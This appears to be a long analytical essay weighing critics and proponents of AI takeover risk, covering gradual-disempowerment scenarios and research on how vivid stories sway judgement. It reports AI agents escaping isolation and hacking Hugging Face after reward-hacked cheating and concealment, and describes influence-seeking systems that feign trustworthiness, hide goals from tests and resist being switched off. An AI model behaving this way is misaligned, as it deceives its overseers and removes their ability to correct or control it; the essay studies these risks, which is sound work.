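One reply, made in the LessWrong post *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, is that probability applies to unprecedented catastrophes as well as to coin tosses and football matches. The post adds that many people who worry about AI are also critical of *AI 2027*, and of treating present language models as the kind of AI that could end humanity. The point about probability is correct. People have to make decisions about unprecedented events, and a number at least makes clear how worried someone is, whereas "a serious risk" could mean 2% or 60%.

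To be more than a feeling, a probability estimate has to change with new evidence, and the person who gives it should be able to explain what changed it. Someone who calls the scenarios preposterous is also implying a probability, presumably well below 1%, and should be able to explain it in the same way. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, proposes dismissing long-range forecasts held with low confidence. That would be reasonable if we could postpone the decision until the forecasts improved, but less so if the predicted event might happen first.

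By late November the discussion had largely moved on from paperclips. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduced a podcast interview with Pinker by asking whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the estimates come from. These questions concern the premises, and both sides could try to answer them. Robbins thought Pinker and Alexander already agreed that the technology is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. They differ on at least one policy, though, because Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

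### Who is speaking

Part of the quarrel was about personal attacks. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker denied ever calling Alexander names and said that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". Alexander answered that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable", and that he would enjoy reading it back to Pinker on a stage and watching him squirm.

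Pinker's distinction is correct but hard to keep to. "Preposterous" describes a scenario and "paranoid" describes a person, but anyone who believes a preposterous scenario will look a bit foolish. The critic needs to give a reason that would still apply if someone more likeable had made the claim.

Arguments about the people making a claim are sometimes relevant. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger supported his warning by putting the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* said only "Wow. Oh my god." when the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure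 "not unreasonable" on the programme.

Ball has a point. If someone gives a number without an argument, listeners can rely only on the speaker's judgement, so they should ask how good it is and what might distort it. The speaker's salary matters much less when the speaker gives an argument that listeners can check.

Ball goes further and thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. He traces the idea of artificial beings that threaten us from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), which gave us the word "robot", to Skynet. Meanwhile the public hears less about stolen intellectual property, lost jobs, and the power of a few companies. He quotes the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who warns that building regulation around "a future fantasy" makes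 us lose sight of "where the real power lies".

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers a cruder form of this charge, that companies invented the danger to advertise their products, to distract from present harms, or to get governments to ban their smaller rivals. He replies that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

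This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere and not confined to people with shares in AI companies, but weaker evidence that the fear is correct. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that any number of experts can share the same biases, and that counting experts is a poor substitute for evidence. Alexander's evidence doesn't refute Ball either, because a sincere warning can still suit the person who gives it and crowd out other news. Ball himself says that the technology companies now seem to believe their own myth.

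If Ball is right about all of this, journalists should interview other people, and perhaps governments should deal with present harms first, but that wouldn't make an AI takeover impossible or even unlikely. A tobacco company that funded research into air pollution to distract people from the dangers of smoking could still be funding accurate research.

Defector's article on Coxon and Hubinger mixes the two kinds of attack more freely. It calls their claims "laughable on their face" when applied to present AI, and promises that Autocorrect will not exterminate humanity. Most of the rest is about the engineers, whom it describes as profit-hungry and self-important. It points out that nearly all of those who predict doom keep going to work, and suggests that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue only about how to build it.

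The remark about going to work is the most interesting of these. If someone says that a factory may kill everyone and keeps working there, it is fair to doubt that they mean it. But they may stay for another reason, such as expecting someone more careless to take their place. Their decision to stay is evidence about their sincerity or courage, not about whether the factory is dangerous. The remark doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't work for an AI company and think nobody should build superintelligence.

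The article in Defector is right that no current chatbot is about to exterminate anyone, but Coxon and Hubinger were talking about the next several years, so what matters is what later systems will be able to do. "Autocorrect" is badly out of date even as a description of AI in 2026. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* recounts how in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, worked out how to communicate and hacked into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. The Defector article ends by admitting that the people it mocks may be right and hinting that people could find out by smashing the machines, which is more drastic than what most of those it mocks have proposed.

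### Fear from the films

Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, has at times argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence. But in an interview with Yascha Mounk, he called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction and the entertainment industry. He put it in the same class as aliens landing tomorrow, saying that he can't rule it out, but the probability appears to be low and nobody runs around worrying about it.

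The surveys of film audiences give little support to his account of where the fear comes from. Suppose he is right anyway. If people would believe in an AI takeover whether or not the danger was real, then the number of believers tells us very little. That is a good reason to ignore opinion polls, but it leaves the premises as they were. (Mounk mentioned a stranger possibility, that AI systems trained on science fiction might pick up ideas from its plots. In that case the films would be adding to the danger as well as to the fear.)

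The comparison with aliens leaves out the important fact that several companies are openly spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build AI more capable than people, whereas nobody is trying to bring aliens here. Kaplan would need a reason to think that the companies will fail, or that their success would be harmless.

He comes closer to giving one when he discusses Hugging Face. He says the press described a gang of machines breaking out of prison, when in fact OpenAI had switched off its safety controls for a test and built the test environment badly. The thousand agents were a single program running many times in parallel. He blames "incompetence and negligence".

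This corrects the impression that the agents had formed a conspiracy with aims of its own. It is less comforting about the future, because it explains how the agents were able to do what they did but not why they tried. It also weakens Pinker's 2018 reassurance that clever designers would test a powerful AI first, since, if Kaplan is right about the incident, one of the leading companies made a serious mistake in the testing itself.

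### The demand for a mechanism

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls the paperclip maximizer farcical, but it also makes the most useful demand of any of these critics, which is to examine "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes" and the assumptions behind impressive figures. Its two authors claim no special knowledge of AI. They learned this approach by spending much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse. They found that new risks usually look a lot like old ones, and that the remedies are less sweeping than either side expects.

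A critic can turn this demand into a serious objection. Suppose the critic shows that diamondoid bacteria won't work, and a believer replies that they were only an example. When the critic asks for a better example, the believer says that nobody can predict the moves of a much stronger player. When the critic points out that AI systems mostly behave well, the believer answers that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was sure of winning. Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the theory compatible with almost anything that could happen before the catastrophe, and events can't support a theory that no event could count against.

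People can sometimes recognize a danger without knowing how it causes harm. Doctors could tell from death rates that smoking causes lung cancer well before they understood in detail how it does so. There is no comparable record of past AI takeovers, so the case for that risk depends much more on a good account of how one could happen.

The more a person claims, the more detailed their account must be. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of takeover needs to describe a route with no step that we know to be impossible, and give some reason to think an AI might take it. Someone who says that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence also has to show why none of the more hopeful outcomes would happen. Neither should have to predict exactly how events will unfold, because that requirement would rule out warnings about almost any new danger.

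Believers have three decent replies to the charge that their theory is untestable.

They can point out that people test many theories in parts. Nobody can find out whether a large nuclear war would cause a worldwide famine without fighting one, but scientists can measure how much smoke burning buildings produce and how long soot stays in the air. Similarly, researchers can test whether AI systems seek resources in unrelated tasks, as Alparslan and colleagues tried to do on a small scale.

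They can also say that the theory does rule something out. If capable agents tend to seek control, systems too weak to hide this tendency should sometimes show it. The theory would have looked less plausible if AI systems had grown steadily more capable without ever breaking out of a test or deceiving their makers. But proponents can't also count good behaviour as evidence of danger. If a safe AI and a deceptive one would behave equally well in a test, good behaviour in that test should leave the estimate of danger unchanged.

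Finally, they can explain part of the mechanism by quoting Breakthrough Journal, which attributes the Hugging Face attack to training. In its account, undetected cheating earned a reward, which reinforced both the cheating and the covering up. The agents then used the same tactics in new situations, where OpenAI had given them impossible tasks and a poorly secured environment. Breakthrough Journal presents this explanation as deflationary, since no machine acts of its own volition. But it also describes fairly clearly how training can produce behaviour that nobody wanted and teach a system to conceal it.

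Critics of the word "misalignment" call it incoherent because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys. This shows that we have to specify whose intentions a model fails to serve. A model that helps a terrorist does what its user wants but its maker forbids. Takeover is easier to classify as misalignment, since it would go against nearly everyone's wishes.

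Nobody has explained the later part of the mechanism, how a model would go from cheating on a test to gaining control over humanity's future. The paper is right that researchers have generalized from incidents like this one well beyond the conditions in which they occurred. It compares such tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft until something breaks. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models that companies have released with reasonable safeguards.

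They also discuss a 2025 attempt to do what they ask, in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to show that various routes to extinction were impossible. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though there are enough to kill hundreds of millions or even billions. It couldn't rule out an AI that secretly produces huge quantities of potent greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could take over so much industry unnoticed couldn't make more warheads.

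One possible answer is that governments guard the materials for warheads much more closely than ordinary chemicals. Whether or not that is enough, RAND and its critics were arguing about a particular step that could be checked against the facts, and mockery of paperclips never addresses such a step. The RAND study was about extinction, however, and an AI could take control without killing everyone. An article in Breakthrough Journal makes the related point that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, since a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable.

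### What would satisfy both sides

In his September letter, Pinker asked why people who value bets shouldn't make them about "verifiable predictions" instead of about who wins over an audience. The suggestion could be applied premise by premise. Before the evidence comes in, each side would name something that would change its mind:

| Premise | What should worry a sceptic | What should reassure a believer |
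|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI completes projects lasting many months in most fields without help | Progress flattens out for years despite much more computing power |
| Goals | A released model, with its safeguards on, secretly works against both its maker and its users | Researchers learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings, and find the intended ones |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with unrelated tasks regularly try to gain resources or avoid being switched off | More capable agents get real chances to do so unobserved and leave them alone |
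| Success | An AI repeatedly beats defenders who have good AI tools of their own | Defenders with weaker AI reliably contain a stronger one |

None of these results would prove or disprove that a takeover will happen. But a sceptic who saw all the results in the middle column would find it hard to keep ridiculing the risk, and all those in the right column together should make a believer much less afraid.

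A reassuring result on instrumental convergence would be the hardest to obtain, because a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the test and behave well because of it. Believers could then dismiss any good result, and sceptics could fairly object. Researchers could avoid this problem by reading a model's goals from its internals, which wouldn't require fooling the model. Until they can do that reliably, sceptics will be partly right that the claim that a well-behaved AI may be hiding its goals is untestable.

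## Stories of gradual and institutional failure

In some stories of AI takeover, people hand over control a little at a time, usually for sensible reasons, and nobody could say afterwards exactly when they lost it. The AI in these stories doesn't need to hide its goals. Several researchers have offered such stories as more realistic than a sudden attack. They are harder to ridicule, but they also make it harder to say what the danger is.

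### Getting what we measure

The best-known of these stories is *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Christiano says that failure probably won't look like the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise, and he describes what he expects instead in two parts.

The first part is about trial and error, which works only when somebody can measure the result fairly soon. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones succeed. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better can't work this way, because the answer may take decades to appear. Christiano gives other examples of this gap:

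| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Fewer reported crimes | Less crime |
| Higher reported satisfaction with life | A good life |
| More wealth on paper | More real control over resources |

Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so he expects it to help far more with the goals on the left. The story then goes roughly like this:

1. People give AI systems measurable targets, such as profits for a company or fewer complaints for a police force.
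2. At first everyone benefits, because hitting the target usually also achieves what people wanted.
3. The two come apart. The police system finds that it can reduce complaints more cheaply by suppressing them and hiding its failures.
4. People notice, choose better targets and forbid particular tricks, which works for a while.
5. The systems become too complicated for people to correct unaided, so people use AI for that job too, and have to give it a measurable target of its own.
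6. Attempts at wider reform fail because millions of systems are working towards targets that the reform would disrupt.

Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People do get richer for a while, and intellectuals disagree about whether anything is wrong. The failure is outer misalignment, as with the robot that turned the Lego brick on its end, but across a whole society.

The first four steps describe what institutions already do, so most of the doubt is about the fifth. One commenter on the post expected people to keep up by using more capable AI to improve their own reasoning. That may happen, but it is hard to measure whether an AI has helped somebody understand a situation, and an AI trained on whether people feel they understand could learn to produce that feeling without the understanding.

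### Systems that seek influence

In the second part of Christiano's account, some of the systems seek influence. Engineers keep whichever systems score well in training. A system that understood the world and sought influence would score well, because it would have to please the engineers to be put to use. The engineers couldn't tell it apart from a system that did as it was told by looking at the scores alone.

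Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. They could be common, because many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence. But training changes a system gradually, so it might become roughly well behaved before it was clever enough to seek influence in this way.

Once such systems were in use, people would struggle to get rid of them. If engineers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed trustworthy, the best way for a system to gain influence would be to seem trustworthy. Some failures would be visible, such as an automated company that took its customers' money and disappeared. But if people were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act.

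Eventually society would depend on automated systems so heavily that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together. A war or a cyberattack might then start a series of failures, during which the influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating because they had more to gain from the aftermath. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He also describes a quieter version, in which automated forces ignore an order from military leaders.

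A commenter objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, and so would police one another. The commenter compared them to world leaders, who could all launch coups tomorrow but don't. Another commenter answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without any close coordination, which shows that a mass betrayal doesn't require a conspiracy. The example also supports Christiano's view of the timing, since the central government was already falling apart when the commanders seized power.

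### A web of companies

Two years later, Critch (2021) told a story in which no AI has to betray anybody, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software companies sell a "management assistant" so good that managers can leave it to run their staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. They also replace their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

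Goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court that the companies are harming consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies slowly use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with changes. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business. The ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process,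 meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step.

He has in effect tested his own story by changing its details. His claim still holds if the events happen in a different order, but it depends on competitive pressure, which makes each company automate. If he is right, shutting down or correcting one company won't help much, and governments would have to reduce the pressure on all of them.

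But the retellings don't show that the process is robust in reality, because Critch chose how each one ends. Critch also needs to explain why a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would lose to the others, or why its shareholders would lose control of it. Such a company could automate just as fully and trade just as quickly, and its shareholders would still need breathable air.

Critch's fastest version is much easier to mock. Automated organisations that trade in a digital currency are building 100,000 free houses a day by the end of their first year, and they give some homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition. In the second year they cover the planet with factories that build more factories. Critch points out the resemblance to grey goo.

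### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though less visibly, that institutions can't function without people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers work to supply it, and she can pay them mainly because her own work is useful to somebody. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century.

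Governments depend on people in much the same way. They need workers to tax, officials to carry out policy, and soldiers and police who will obey. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces reasonably content. Historians have argued that this dependence encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Every known large state has needed its people, so it is easy to overlook how much that need protects them.

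An invented country can illustrate what would change if AI removed a government's need for workers. Its government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion from workers and $20 billion from companies. A training programme costs $5 billion a year and raises workers' earnings enough to increase their tax payments by 10%, or $8 billion. The programme brings in $3 billion more than it costs, so the government would have reason to fund it even if it cared only about money.

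Then automated firms take over most of the work. The government now collects $300 billion, only $15 billion of it from workers. The same programme still costs $5 billion but now brings in $1.5 billion. A strike that halved workers' payments would once have cost the government $40 billion, or 40% of its income. Now it would cost $7.5 billion, or 2.5%, and the factories would keep running.

The government could still provide the training, and could afford it more easily than before. But it has lost a financial reason to do so, and citizens have lost a way to insist on it. Citizens can still vote, so the argument depends on whether elections would keep working without the other kinds of pressure. Kulveit and colleagues fear they wouldn't, because politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and explain laws, and automated police could break up protests before they grew.

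The closest real example to these stories is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources rather than from taxing its people. Such states tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. But Norway still needs its people as soldiers, nurses and officials, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its people's work.

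Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, harmful ideas can survive without healthy human believers.

People might try to use one institution to repair another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues support taxes on AI revenue, but warn that this solution shifts the burden, because citizens who live on government payments have no economic power over the government, while it has gained a great deal over them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, argues that countries should pass the tax before governments lose their incentive to help people. Passing it that early would provide money for support in time, but it would also make the state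 more dependent on AI revenue, which is how the problem in the invented country began.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a more general distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. On the decisive hypothesis, AI causes an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) through an abrupt, large-scale event. Her example is the paperclip maximizer. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms interact and weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

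Her own scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

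Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 spread from one region and affected economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most economies recovered, so it gives little reason to think a collapse would be permanent.

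Her story also ends differently from the others, in a catastrophe that AI helps to cause but without an AI takeover. Later writers sometimes combine the two outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, then illustrates it with a chart based on a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live.

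| Story | What drives it | Must an AI want power? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, part one | Targets that only roughly match what people want | No | People can no longer steer society |
| Christiano, part two | Training that can't tell influence-seekers from obedient systems | Yes | A sudden breakdown, or orders that no machine obeys |
| Critch | Competition between companies | No | Things that people need to live run out |
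| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that stop needing people | No | People lose their influence, and perhaps their livelihoods |
| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms that reinforce each other | No | A shock causes permanent collapse |

### Why they are harder to mock

A machine that turns people into paperclips is easier to ridicule than a police force that improves its crime figures without reducing crime, or a company that lobbies against regulation, because the last two are familiar. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes.

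The stories also avoid most of what critics have attacked in other takeover scenarios. They don't depend on microscopic machines that nobody knows how to build. Apart from Christiano's second part, they don't require an AI to seek power, so Pinker's and LeCun's argument that intelligence brings no urge to dominate doesn't apply to them. Competition between people drives the failure, as instrumental convergence does in the paperclip story, and hardly anyone doubts that companies and countries compete.

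These stories still depend on the premise that AI will become extremely capable. Kulveit and colleagues' story requires systems that can do almost every job better and more cheaply than a person, and someone who thinks this is centuries away has no reason to worry about it. The familiar early steps also don't make the later ones likely. Readers may accept the lobbying because they have seen it, and then accept the disappearing oxygen because it comes at the end of the same story, but the claim about oxygen needs its own support.

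Historical comparisons illustrate only part of this kind of failure. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet other people made most of the new fortunes. He also mentions kings who started with absolute power and ended as figureheads. Both groups lost power without being attacked, but the aristocrats lost it to other humans, and many of their descendants are still very comfortable.

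### What they give up

These stories have no villain, so people who want to prevent the disaster don't know whom to stop. Most also give no date for it. They are difficult to picture too, because a photograph can show a drone but not a parliament's gradual loss of power. Writers try to make up for this with comparisons. Kasirzadeh uses the story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils, though real frogs tend to jump out. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an automated economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by a system they can neither understand nor influence.

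Some writers add specific dates and events to the gradual story. Kasirzadeh gives hers a year and a blackout, which makes it easier to remember but less gradual. Critch attaches probabilities to his, so it is a forecast and critics can fairly judge it as one. In a 2024 passage quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He puts 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

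The most serious drawback of these stories is that they blur the line between catastrophe and ordinary decline. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. They compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than before but have little influence over the states they live in.

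They regard powerlessness as an enormous loss even if people live comfortably, because humanity could no longer choose its own future. Someone who mainly wants people to be healthy and well fed might disagree, and no evidence about AI would settle that disagreement. Gradual failure also offers no obvious moment to raise the alarm. Christiano suspects there may never be a point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

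### Would people notice?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might see this happening and still be unable to stop it, because pressure on one institution spreads to the others. If voters want to protect jobs, for example, companies that have saved money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising, and a country that protects them may lose business to its neighbours. Christiano gave a related warning in an interview on AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the system could prevent them from taking it back.

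Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts too fatalistic. He complains that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects protest movements and countermovements to form, countries to take different paths, and individuals to become attached to AI or turn against it. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

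Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh's citizens resist surveillance, though it only increases, and her diagram allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues list many ways to intervene. But Jedlička is right that the opposition never wins in these stories, and neither paper explains why it must always lose.

History only partly supports him. Workers won the vote and shorter hours when factories couldn't run without them, and AI might remove that advantage. Past reforms are therefore good evidence that people can change course while their labor is still needed, but much weaker evidence that they could do so later. Jedlička doesn't promise a smooth recovery either. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, and he thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to that expectation as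 well as from the technology itself.

Another hope is that people could ask trustworthy AI systems whether a policy would eventually leave them powerless, which might help them avoid the worst mistakes. Such warnings would help, but they wouldn't make rival countries cooperate, and an AI that faithfully served a government might not help citizens overhaul it. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, commenters disagreed about whether corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would solve the problem. Much depends on who does the correcting, since an AI that accepts every correction from an irresponsible company does little to protect everyone else.

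### Owners without wages

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people would stop earning wages, but calls the argument that they would lose economic power "unconvincing as stated". People could still own the automated companies, perhaps through pension funds, and live on the profits. Taxes on these owners could support people who owned nothing. The author describes the notes as very rough, and finds a version of the story without power-seeking AI interesting but is not sure it is plausible.

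This is the best economic objection, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on people losing income, and income doesn't have to come from work. They can reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. They also cite Beren Millidge, who uses the landed aristocracy to show that owning most of today's wealth doesn't guarantee a large share of tomorrow's. These replies make it doubtful that shares would protect people forever, but they don't show that owners would lose out within a few years. A lot could depend on how widely people held shares before the wages stopped.

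### Can anyone test it?

A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims. This is a reasonable complaint, because a story in which rising prosperity may hide a loss of control is compatible with nearly any economic news. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said of a later account of takeover that he could remove almost any single factor and some risk would remain. His conclusion is therefore hard to refute by attacking one detail, but it is also hard to know what would count against it.

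Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to measure:

- AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital
- the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make
- the proportion of widely read or watched material that AI systems create
- how complicated laws become, and how much AI contributes to legal decisions and policy

A lasting fall in labour's share of income to far below 60% would support the first stage of their argument. If the share fell that far in several democracies and their governments remained just as responsive to voters, that would count against the next stage. It is harder to tell an AI that helps a person decide from one that has effectively taken over the decision, and they admit this problem is unsolved.

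*Who's in Charge?* (2026) approaches this by studying real conversations with language models. It looks for "situational disempowerment", which depends on whether people see reality accurately, know what matters to them, and act on it. Deferring to an AI doesn't automatically count, just as following a doctor's advice doesn't necessarily make a patient powerless. This connects to the larger story because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if what the teams produced no longer reflected human values. Conversations can show whether individuals are losing control of their decisions, but researchers would need evidence about markets and governments to show that competition rewards this loss.

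### A complaint about capitalism?

A sceptic might say that these stories restate an old complaint about capitalism. Chiang said something similar about the paperclip maximizer, and Christiano concedes that in the short term his story looks much like corporate lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues cite Leggett's argument that companies already pursue profit in ways that conflict with human welfare.

The resemblance is real, but it doesn't refute the story. If companies already harm people when the law is weak, that is some evidence that the mechanism exists. The new claim is that this harm is limited at present because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. The claim applies to a state-run economy too, since a planning ministry could replace its workers as easily as a company could, and rival governments would still compete. The usual remedy for the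 old complaint is for the state to take more of the profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues think this would leave people dangerously dependent on the state, so they aren't just repeating the old complaint.

### Slow beginnings and sudden endings

Gradual stories could also distract people from faster dangers. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if engineers learn to make AI do what its users and developers want, but he stresses that several more dramatic things could go wrong first. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, thought the stereotypical sudden catastrophe was still quite plausible. He worried that a vivid story about one risk would make readers forget the others.

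Christiano's own replies suggest that a "gradual" failure may still be quick. The researcher Carl Shulman complained that the post gave readers the impression that robot armies would never seize control. Christiano agreed that they probably would, perhaps about a year after people could no longer steer events. He had concentrated on the earlier period because he thought people could still have prevented the disaster then, but he admitted that this period might seem pretty brief to an onlooker.

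Shulman doubted that a halfway state would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to repair the damage, and that if they had lost the ability to repair it, they would soon lose nearly everything else. If he is right, slow decline and sudden takeover are often two stages of the same process, and people need to prepare for both. Kasirzadeh recommends both central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of regulators who watch for smaller harms adding up. A government that only tracked gradual changes, such as those in labour's share of income, could fail to notice a sudden loss of control over its army.

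## What experiments show about vivid and plausible stories

Experiments could test Wei Dai's worry that a vivid story about one risk would make readers forget the others. They could also test two common beliefs about takeover stories, that vivid ones persuade people and that implausible ones put them off. For decades, psychologists have studied how detail affects judgement. Experiments on AI messages are newer, and most use headlines or slogans instead of whole stories.

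### Why a detailed event can seem likelier

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who published it in 1983. They asked 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting congress to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Some people judged an outcome on its own, while others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. These were the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers):

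| Who judged | Outcome | Alone | With a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (an earthquake in California causes it) |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (and Russia invades Poland) |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (and oil prices rise dramatically) |

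If Russia invades Poland and relations are suspended, then relations are suspended, so the longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one. Yet the forecasters who read the longer description gave an estimate more than three times as high as those who read the shorter one. Most of the forecasters were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

The participants didn't contradict themselves, because each saw only one version. Those who read about Poland were given a way that relations could collapse, while the others may not have thought of one. A takeover story could also raise a reader's estimate legitimately, by describing a possibility the reader had missed, or it could do so only because its events fit together well, and we can't tell which from the higher estimate alone.

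But people also make this mistake when they can compare the two descriptions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When other students estimated how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake. Someone telling a takeover story could likewise ask how many of 100 possible futures include a takeover, and in how many of those the AI uses nanomachines.

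Some details raise estimates more than others. In another test, people ranked how likely the police were to reach various conclusions about a businessman under investigation. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When a second group's version added that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, the figure rose to 50%. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have come to mind anyway. A company's lobbying or a bribed official could meet all three conditions in a takeover story. Microscopic machines explain the deaths well and wouldn't have occurred to most readers, but few readers will find them likely.

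Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how often people make such errors in ordinary life. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could mislead people badly as the main way of estimating probabilities. They also warned that people who rely on scenarios tend to rate an outcome with one chain of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who reads a single takeover story may therefore overestimate the chance of that story and underestimate the combined chance of all the others.

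### Absorption, closeness and victims

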